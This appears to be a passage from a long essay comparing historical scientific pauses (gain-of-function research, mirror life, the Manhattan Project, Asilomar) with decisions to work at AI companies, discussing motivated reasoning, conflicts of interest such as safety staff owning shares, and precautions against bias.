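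Governments, which paid for most of the work, had more power to stop it. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House halted new funding for experiments expected to make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. The government replaced the halt with case-by-case reviews in December 2017.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but the deadline passed in September without a new policy. Within 14 years, researchers in this field have had to plan around a voluntary pause, a funding halt, a review system and an executive order,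 and the limits have depended a good deal on who was president.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but living things nearly always use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread largely unchecked.

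Some of the 38 had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one with American government money. She changed her mind about the danger after talking to specialists in other fields about what might happen if a mirror cell got out, and she gave up the work.

Stopping was easier because the scientists had little to give up. The paper put mirror bacteria at least a decade away, and nobody was making money from them. Their most useful application was probably drugs that the body breaks down slowly, which chemists can make from mirror molecules without a mirror cell. The scientists also knew of no rival who was about to build one.

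Scientists have since discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium in 2025. They mostly agree that nobody should build a mirror cell, but not on how far short of one to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would help drug makers but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has warned against restricting the molecular work along with the cells. An agreement not to build mirror ribosomes would be a harder test of restraint, because some researchers already want them.

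### What separates the cases

| | Rival feared | Benefit close at hand | Careers at stake | Number of actors | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project after 1944** | Germany no longer; for some, the Soviet Union | A quicker end to the war with Japan | Some feared for theirs | One project, thousands of staff | The government, which wanted the bomb |
| **Biopreparat** | An American programme that had ended | New weapons, and money for biology | Rank, privileges, perhaps safety | One state, about 32,000 staff | The government, which wanted the weapons; a treaty without inspectors |
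| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–75** | Other laboratories, for credit only | Powerful research tools | Months of delay | A modest number of laboratories | NIH, through funding |
| **H5N1, 2012** | None, but the virus might evolve | Better warning of a pandemic | A year of delay | A few dozen researchers | Governments, through funding |
| **Mirror life, 2024** | None known | Little that needs a mirror cell | A few research projects | A handful of laboratories | Funders; no binding ban |

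The scientists who went on, unlike those who paused, had been told that an enemy was building the same weapon. The first two projects also had governments that wanted them to continue, which the last three lacked, so these cases can't show that fear of an enemy is what keeps people going. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and five cases cover at most five of those combinations, too few to separate one cause from another.

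Comparisons within a single case are more informative because fewer things differ. The scientists in Chicago and Los Alamos worked for the same government against the same enemies. Chicago produced a report and a petition with 70 signatures, while the best-known protest at Los Alamos was a single meeting that ended in agreement to carry on. The most obvious difference is that people at Los Alamos were exhausted and close to success. Chicago also had Szilard, who would probably have started a petition wherever he worked. Rotblat and Wilson were at the same laboratory and had access to much the same news. But Rotblat had decided beforehand exactly what the bomb was for, so it was easier for him to notice when that purpose no longer applied.

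How much scientists lose by stopping also matters, perhaps more than anything else in the table. In these three cases, the pauses meant losing some months, a year and a distant ambition, but nobody gave up a working weapon or a large income.

Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons is an exception, since he made it in the middle of the Cold War and already had a working programme. The New York Review reports that the biologist Matthew Meselson had sent Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger a memorandum arguing that an American programme would pioneer a technology that would then spread to other states. This reverses the control argument, because a careful country that builds first ends up teaching the others how. The United States could stop because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet leaders did not stop, and used the treaty banning biological weapons as cover, but there is little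 sign that the United States was less safe for having kept its word.

Agreement among scientists has rarely been enough to stop a technology when someone with the means to develop it disagreed. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb over his advisers' objections, and He Jiankui edited embryos despite a broad consensus against it.

These cases are not a representative sample, because they are famous for what happened next, and a chemist who quietly abandons a dangerous idea leaves no public record. Scientists might look more cautious in a different selection, such as one that included the many safety rules researchers follow without complaint. They might also look less cautious, since researchers went back to work after two of the three pauses described here.

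### Where the comparison with AI fails

Rotblat and Alibek could both learn that the rival they feared didn't exist. AI companies have real rivals that release products every few months, so in this respect the replacement claim is better supported for AI than it was for either weapon. But the companies can't observe whether those rivals would carry on if everyone else agreed to stop.

Research on mirror life has an unusually clear stopping point, and chemists can get much of the benefit without going past it. In AI, the same model can be both valuable and dangerous, and each improvement tends to increase both the value and the danger. Nobody can identify a single AI experiment, comparable to the first test of the atomic bomb, that everyone could agree to postpone.

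People at AI companies are also freer to leave and say why than some of these scientists were. Rotblat had to pretend he was leaving because of his wife, and Markin may have died for leaving. Coxon posted his reasons online, and a senior colleague replied within a day. So if few people resign from AI companies over the danger, enforced silence is a weaker explanation than it was at Los Alamos, and money is probably a stronger one.

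Asilomar is also a limited guide to research done for profit. The scientists there mostly worked for universities and public institutes, and depended on a few public funders who could enforce whatever the scientists agreed. Berg warned in 2008 that researchers should settle such questions with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. He may have been too pessimistic, since the first biotechnology companies generally followed the NIH rules voluntarily. But those rules let the companies keep working, whereas a company that stopped training AI models would have to explain the decision to its shareholders.

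## What a motive shows, and which precautions help

Rotblat thought that some of his colleagues finished the atomic bomb because they wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and others because they feared for their careers. Even if he was right about their motives, they may have been right to finish it. Someone who rejects a belief only because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy, since people can arrive at a true belief for bad reasons.

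The writer C. S. Lewis named a popular form of this mistake "Bulverism" in a 1941 essay. The name comes from a character he invented, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that you never have to refute an opponent, since you can assume he is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly.

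In the same essay, Lewis imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had plenty of money in the bank. To find out whether this was wishful thinking, someone would have to check his arithmetic rather than study his character. His wishes would help explain the conclusion only if the arithmetic was wrong.

Lewis's advice works well for sums, which anyone can check. When a company claims that it makes an AI catastrophe less likely, many of the figures behind the claim are guesses, and the company's own staff know the most about several of them. Outsiders have to take some of the claim on trust, so the staff's motives for believing it matter.

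### When a motive counts

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Every belief has a cause, so finding one isn't enough to show that the belief is unjustified. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory both causes and justifies his belief, because Owen is usually a boy's name. If the baby had been a girl, he would probably remember a different name.

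A cause does more damage if it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain AI company makes the world safer, and asks two people. One is an independent researcher, who would say yes 80% of the time if the company helps and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The other is an employee who badly wants the answer to be yes, and would say so 98% of the time if the company helps and 70% of the time if it doesn't. With these invented numbers, the outsider should end up with the following chances that the company helps:

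| | After hearing "yes" | After hearing "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent researcher** | 80% | 20% |
| **Employee** | 58% | 6% |

The employee's yes is weak evidence, because it is only 1.4 times as likely if the company helps as if it doesn't (98 ÷ 70). But it still counts slightly in the company's favor. At most, a motive can cancel the support that a person's statement would otherwise have given. Critics who show that a chief executive profits from a belief therefore haven't shown that the belief is false.

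The employee's no, on the other hand, is worth more than the researcher's, because an employee with that motive would rarely say no if the company helped. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence therefore deserves more weight than a colleague's assurance that things are going well. (An employee who has quarrelled with the company may have a motive for saying no, in which case the bottom row of the table doesn't apply.)

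Asking whether someone would have believed something anyway can also mislead. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her feelings, so she would have believed he was well either way. She still knows he is well, because she can see him. The relevant question is whether the method she actually used, looking at him, would have deceived her if he had been ill.

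Similarly, an engineer who would have found some excuse to stay at an AI company may still have a sound argument for staying. If the engineer can write the argument out step by step, other people can check it and ignore the engineer's motives, but those motives matter a great deal when the argument rests on "I know these people, and they're careful".

### Suspecting other people

People often dismiss those who disagree with them as biased, and Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asked when they have good reason to. In one bad argument, people assume they are right and conclude that their opponent is mistaken. Since the opponent is as clever and well informed as they are, they reason, only bias can explain the mistake. Anyone could use this argument against any opponent, including one who knows far more than they do.

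Suspicion is more reasonable when someone has seen overwhelming evidence and still rejects it, like a member of the Flat Earth Society who has looked at photographs of Earth from space. But there is no overwhelming evidence about whether a particular company makes AI safer, so neither side has this reason to suspect the other.

A third approach is to point to something known to distort judgement. Suppose you thought Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest, and the man next to you thought the opposite. If he is Aksel's father, you can reasonably discount his opinion. But Ballantyne adds that the father might also be a professional contest judge who has trained himself not to favour his own pupils. People seldom look for facts like that about their opponents. Someone who discounts an AI researcher's opinion because the researcher owns shares should also ask whether that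 researcher has ever argued for a decision that would make the shares fall.

This approach can also discredit the person who uses it. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly aims to speed up AI, wrote an essay criticising a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI warn of extinction. In an online argument about the essay, one reader suggested that the founders favoured conclusions that would profit them. Another answered that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that extinction was unlikely.

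The two cases aren't quite equal. As others pointed out, Yudkowsky and Soares could probably earn similar money elsewhere, while a successful founder might become a billionaire. Yudkowsky said that he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. One of the founders replied that he had publicly doubted the case for extinction for years before he had a company that could profit from that doubt. These facts help readers judge how far to trust each of them, but not whether the book's arguments are sound. One participant complained that almost nobody had discussed the essay itself.

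Critics of AI also have more than money at stake. Someone who has predicted catastrophe for 20 years would lose their reputation, and perhaps most of their friends, if they decided it wasn't coming. Someone who has given up a career over the danger has a reason to hope it is real.

### Why looking inward doesn't settle it

The remaining approach is to claim to be the unbiased party, but people are poor judges of their own bias. In a 2002 paper, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described a bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias much more readily in others than in oneself. Stanford students read descriptions of several common biases and rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American. In another study in the paper, most participants rated themselves above average on various personal qualities, then read that people tend to do this because they are biased. Only about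 a quarter accepted that bias had affected their own ratings.

The effect has held up better than many in this field. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues reproduced it in 2021 with larger samples. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people who did better on tests of thinking ability did not have a smaller blind spot than others.

According to Ballantyne, part of the explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. They judge others by their actions, but they judge themselves by looking for signs of bias in their own minds. They find none, because most biases leave no signs there, and they may also remember how hard they tried to be fair. Pronin and Matthew Kugler showed in 2007 that giving people honest reports of what others had been thinking didn't remove the blind spot. Participants accepted that the others felt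 unbiased but still thought they were biased. They stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers only after learning how much of our thinking is unconscious.

Disagreement makes this worse. Students in the United States and Canada who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in President George W. Bush's motives than students who supported it did. If I assume I see the facts as they are, there must be something wrong with anyone who has the same facts and disagrees.

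Ballantyne compares a biased person to a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen ruins people's judgement without making them feel any different. In an experiment early in the last century, two scientists turned blue and shaky in a low-pressure chamber, but when onlookers let in some air, one of the scientists wrote an indignant note about it. A pilot who knows about this effect needs an oxygen meter, because rechecking the fuel calculation relies on the same possibly impaired judgement.

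He concludes that people should often be less confident in their controversial opinions, because they can't dismiss their opponents as easily as they thought. This doesn't mean that everyone should be equally unsure. *Bias Defended*, a reply to several critics including Ballantyne, argues that an unbiased person is generally better placed than a biased one to keep their opinion when others disagree. That seems right, since a pilot with enough oxygen is more likely to have done the sum correctly. But pilots can't tell whether they have enough oxygen by how clear-headed they feel. Similarly, an engineer who has examined their motives for working at an AI company and found nothing wrong can't tell from this whether they are biased.

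### Precautions a person can take alone

The simplest precaution is to consider the opposite, by asking whether you would judge the evidence the same way if it supported the other side. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published the follow-up to the death-penalty experiment, showing that this method worked. The students negotiating over a traffic accident also lost most of their bias after listing the weaknesses in their own case.

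An engineer could use the method on the control argument by imagining it came from a recruiter for the company they trust least. If "someone else will build it anyway, and we're more careful" sounds unconvincing from that recruiter, the argument is probably weak no matter who makes it.

But listing too many objections can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who listed two became less inclined to think the outcome had been inevitable, while those who struggled to list ten became more inclined to think so, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. Two or three serious objections are therefore better than a long list, and getting them from somebody who believes them may be better still.

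Later evidence on the original death-penalty experiment is mixed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published large experiments in 2020, one of them modelled on it, and found that people's views moved somewhat towards the evidence they read, even when it was unwelcome. So the problem that considering the opposite is meant to solve may be milder than psychologists used to believe. That is encouraging, but survey participants have far less at stake in the death penalty than an engineer has in a job.

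Another precaution is to write down in advance what would make you stop. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, business students put a marketing budget behind one of two products and then learned that it was doing badly. Students who had set a minimum target beforehand put less new money into the product than those who hadn't.

Medicine may provide stronger evidence that declaring things in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. Of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register beforehand which result they would judge the treatment by, only 2 found one. Earlier researchers could measure many things and emphasise whichever had improved. Ordinary care for heart patients was also improving, which left less for a new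 treatment to add and could also have contributed to the drop.

A good stopping condition for AI is hard to write. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, how capable an AI would have to be before the company should halt. Speaking only for himself, he said no level of capability would settle the question. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals or they would dismiss it, and he didn't think he could specify that point in advance.

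This is a thoughtful answer, but ambiguous evidence is probably the most likely case. People with a lot to lose would then have to judge whether a pause was worthwhile, with no limit written beforehand to hold them to. Companies also revise the limits they have written, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. An individual has an easier task, because they only have to decide when to leave, and many of the relevant facts concern the employer's conduct. A friend could check a commitment such as "I will leave if the company releases a model over the written objection of its own safety team."

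### Precautions that need other people

Having to justify a decision to others helps only under certain conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, and about how people reached their decision more than which decision they reached. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder case. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict were less swayed by the evidence they read first. Those who found out after reading it did no better than people who never had to justify their verdict.

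People who take jobs at AI companies often explain their decision after accepting, to friends whose views they know well. This evidence suggests that such explanations are nearly useless as a check on the decision and mostly give people practice at defending it.

A later study changes part of the advice. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their reasoning, although the second group shared more useful knowledge with others. A forecast that a technology will end the world can't be checked in time to help, but builders can be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts about when rivals will catch up or how long a safety problem will take to solve.

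Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier and more common, but it can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The second group suggested larger amounts, and added about another $4 per jar when the guessers were told how these advisers were paid. The guessers discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so the guessers ended up worse off than if they hadn't been told.

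The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt that the guessers, once fairly warned, could look after themselves, which would be a form of moral licensing. Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict often chose not to have one.

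Some conflicts of interest are unavoidable. When Karnofsky took a post at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2024, he was open about being married to the president of a major AI company. A reader, Adam Scholl, asked whether he might be among the people with the most to lose financially from a pause in AI, and whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky replied, in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away". He said that his wife didn't plan to sell all her shares, which carried important voting rights, and that the decision was hers. He added that he couldn't claim to be impartial about her company even if she owned none of it.

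That was entirely frank, but it didn't help readers work out how much to discount his advice. The guessers in the coin experiment had the same difficulty.

The strongest precaution is to let someone without a stake decide. Ballantyne points to the academic custom of recusal, in which deans and journal editors step aside from decisions where they might be biased. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers had changed, presumably because the new managers didn't have to admit to a mistake of their own. (Banks in trouble may also replace their managers, so this isn't conclusive.)

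A better test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of factories. The regulator's scheme assigned each factory an auditor, paid the auditors from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

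The auditors in the old system had the same training and equipment. An AI company that picks and pays its own outside assessors has set up something like the old system, even if everyone involved is honest. But outsiders know less about AI models than the people who built them, and a model's danger is far harder to measure than a factory's smoke.

### Should safety staff own shares in the company?

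When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help write the description of Claude's character, readers asked about several of these precautions. His post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), contains so many concessions to critics that one of them, Greg Colbourn, thought it read like a full justification for not taking the job. Colbourn wrote that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job" despite knowing deep down that it was wrong. Richard Chappell answered that Carlsmith probably just disagreed about how strong the objections were.

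Colbourn's remark about what Carlsmith knew deep down is Bulverism, and nobody could check it. But he also argued that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working for an international treaty to restrain all the companies, and that argument doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Carlsmith had discussed whether people should work on restraint from outside the companies, though he said little about whether he personally should.

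Another reader asked why Carlsmith was willing to accept shares. The reader argued that anyone whose job is to judge whether an AI is fit to release should take the basic precaution of making sure they won't lose a fortune by saying no.

A different Anthropic employee, who did own shares, replied that the shares made almost no difference. This employee had legally pledged half of them to charity and couldn't remember ever thinking about their value while arguing for something that would cost the company money. The employee added that many colleagues planned to give to similar causes, so even someone who gave up their own shares would want Anthropic to prosper for the sake of those causes. Above all, the employee thought that colleagues and friends distort people's judgement far more than shares do, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco has ten times the effect.

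Someone objected that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there, as the research on the blind spot suggests. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical.

The employee's claim about colleagues may well be true. Many people think peers matter more than money, including the Mechanize founder who had doubts about extinction. But nobody has compared the influence of peers and money in an AI company, and even if colleagues matter ten times as much, that is no reason to keep the smaller bias from money. One participant more sensibly concluded that safety staff should refuse shares and also plan how to cope with their colleagues' influence. The claim about causes also implies that there are fewer disinterested outsiders than there appear to be, because charities that expect large gifts from Anthropic's staff have a stake in Anthropic's success.

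Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and separated two dangers. Shares might bias what an employee believes about safety. They might also lead an employee who sees the danger to prefer the money. Having little power protects people from this temptation better than from wishful thinking. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares, and delaying a model would cut their value by a fifth. If the employee's opinion has a 1% chance of deciding the matter, arguing for the delay costs them $10,000 on average, which a decent person could easily ignore. A chief executive with the same holding who decides alone would lose the whole $1 million by delaying. But an employee can hope that a delay is unnecessary without having any influence over the decision, just as the debaters and returning office workers described earlier had no influence over the facts they were optimistic about.

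He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. He gave weight to how much he could donate, but acknowledged that he also cared about security, freedom and his family. According to another employee, the company matched early employees' gifts three to one on up to half of their shares, so a donor could turn $1 million into $4 million. He also doubted that safety staff alone should give up shares. Unless companies made up the difference in cash, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs building stronger models, and researchers who cared about both safety and money would take the better-paid jobs.

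That is a good objection to relying on individual sacrifice, but a company could reduce the bias fairly cheaply by paying safety staff the same total in cash. Their pay then wouldn't fall by a fifth on the day a model is delayed, though some bias would remain, since people can grow attached to a large salary too.

Carlsmith took other precautions. He had published his main views about AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can compare them with what he says later. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see its shares lose their value. Before he started, he also negotiated the right to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his own work there. He said he would treat being unable to write as he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

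By the standard of the experiments, the dated record of his views and the agreement about writing are the best of these precautions, because other people can check them. His promise to leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake is much weaker, because it depends on his own judgement, which the job might affect. He would not promise in advance to ignore whatever he learned inside the company, and he was right, because such a promise would have kept him from learning from his new colleagues. But it is then important that someone outside the company can tell whether his views changed because he learned something or only drifted. Few people joining an AI company have published anything as candid, so most recruits would do worse by the same standard.

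### An offer accepted too quickly

Knowing all this doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who often writes about how incentives distort people's thinking, said in 2026 that he had accepted a job at Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Resolution soon withdrew the offer because its leaders worried that his public statements about politics would put off other recruits.

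Ngo thought the decision was wrong, but he also criticised himself. Resolution planned to automate alignment research, and he suspected that a system that could do this would be nearly as good at making AI more powerful. He had written a document about that worry and shared it during the interviews, but he never pressed the organisation on how it would avoid the problem, and he signed within days of the offer. He later called it a significant mistake to have accepted without thinking much harder about how joining might do harm. He said that people in his circles tend to avoid thinking about how incentives skew their judgement, and that he had failed to allow for this in his own case even though he often discussed it in general.

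Ngo reached this conclusion after losing the job, when he had a new motive to think badly of Resolution. Some of his criticisms might never have occurred to him otherwise. But he had written the document while he still wanted the job, so resentment at losing it didn't cause the worry. The offer seems to have affected whether he insisted on an answer. Asking was easy, as was clicking the button in the experiment with the hidden payments, but a reply might have forced him to give something up.

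### Questions to answer before accepting

Someone considering such a job could answer a few questions in writing while still free to refuse, and give the answers to a person with no stake in the decision.

1. If I turn this down, what do I think will happen instead, and who outside the company agrees with me?
2. When do I expect each of the company's rivals to match its best model? (Give dates, so that someone can check them.)
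3. Would this argument for joining persuade me if it came from the company I trust least?
4. Which question have I avoided asking my future employer, and what answer am I afraid of?
5. What would the company have to do for me to leave, in terms that a stranger could verify?
6. After two years there, what would leaving cost me in money, friends and standing, and could I bear it?
7. Who will read these answers a year from now and tell me if I have quietly changed them?
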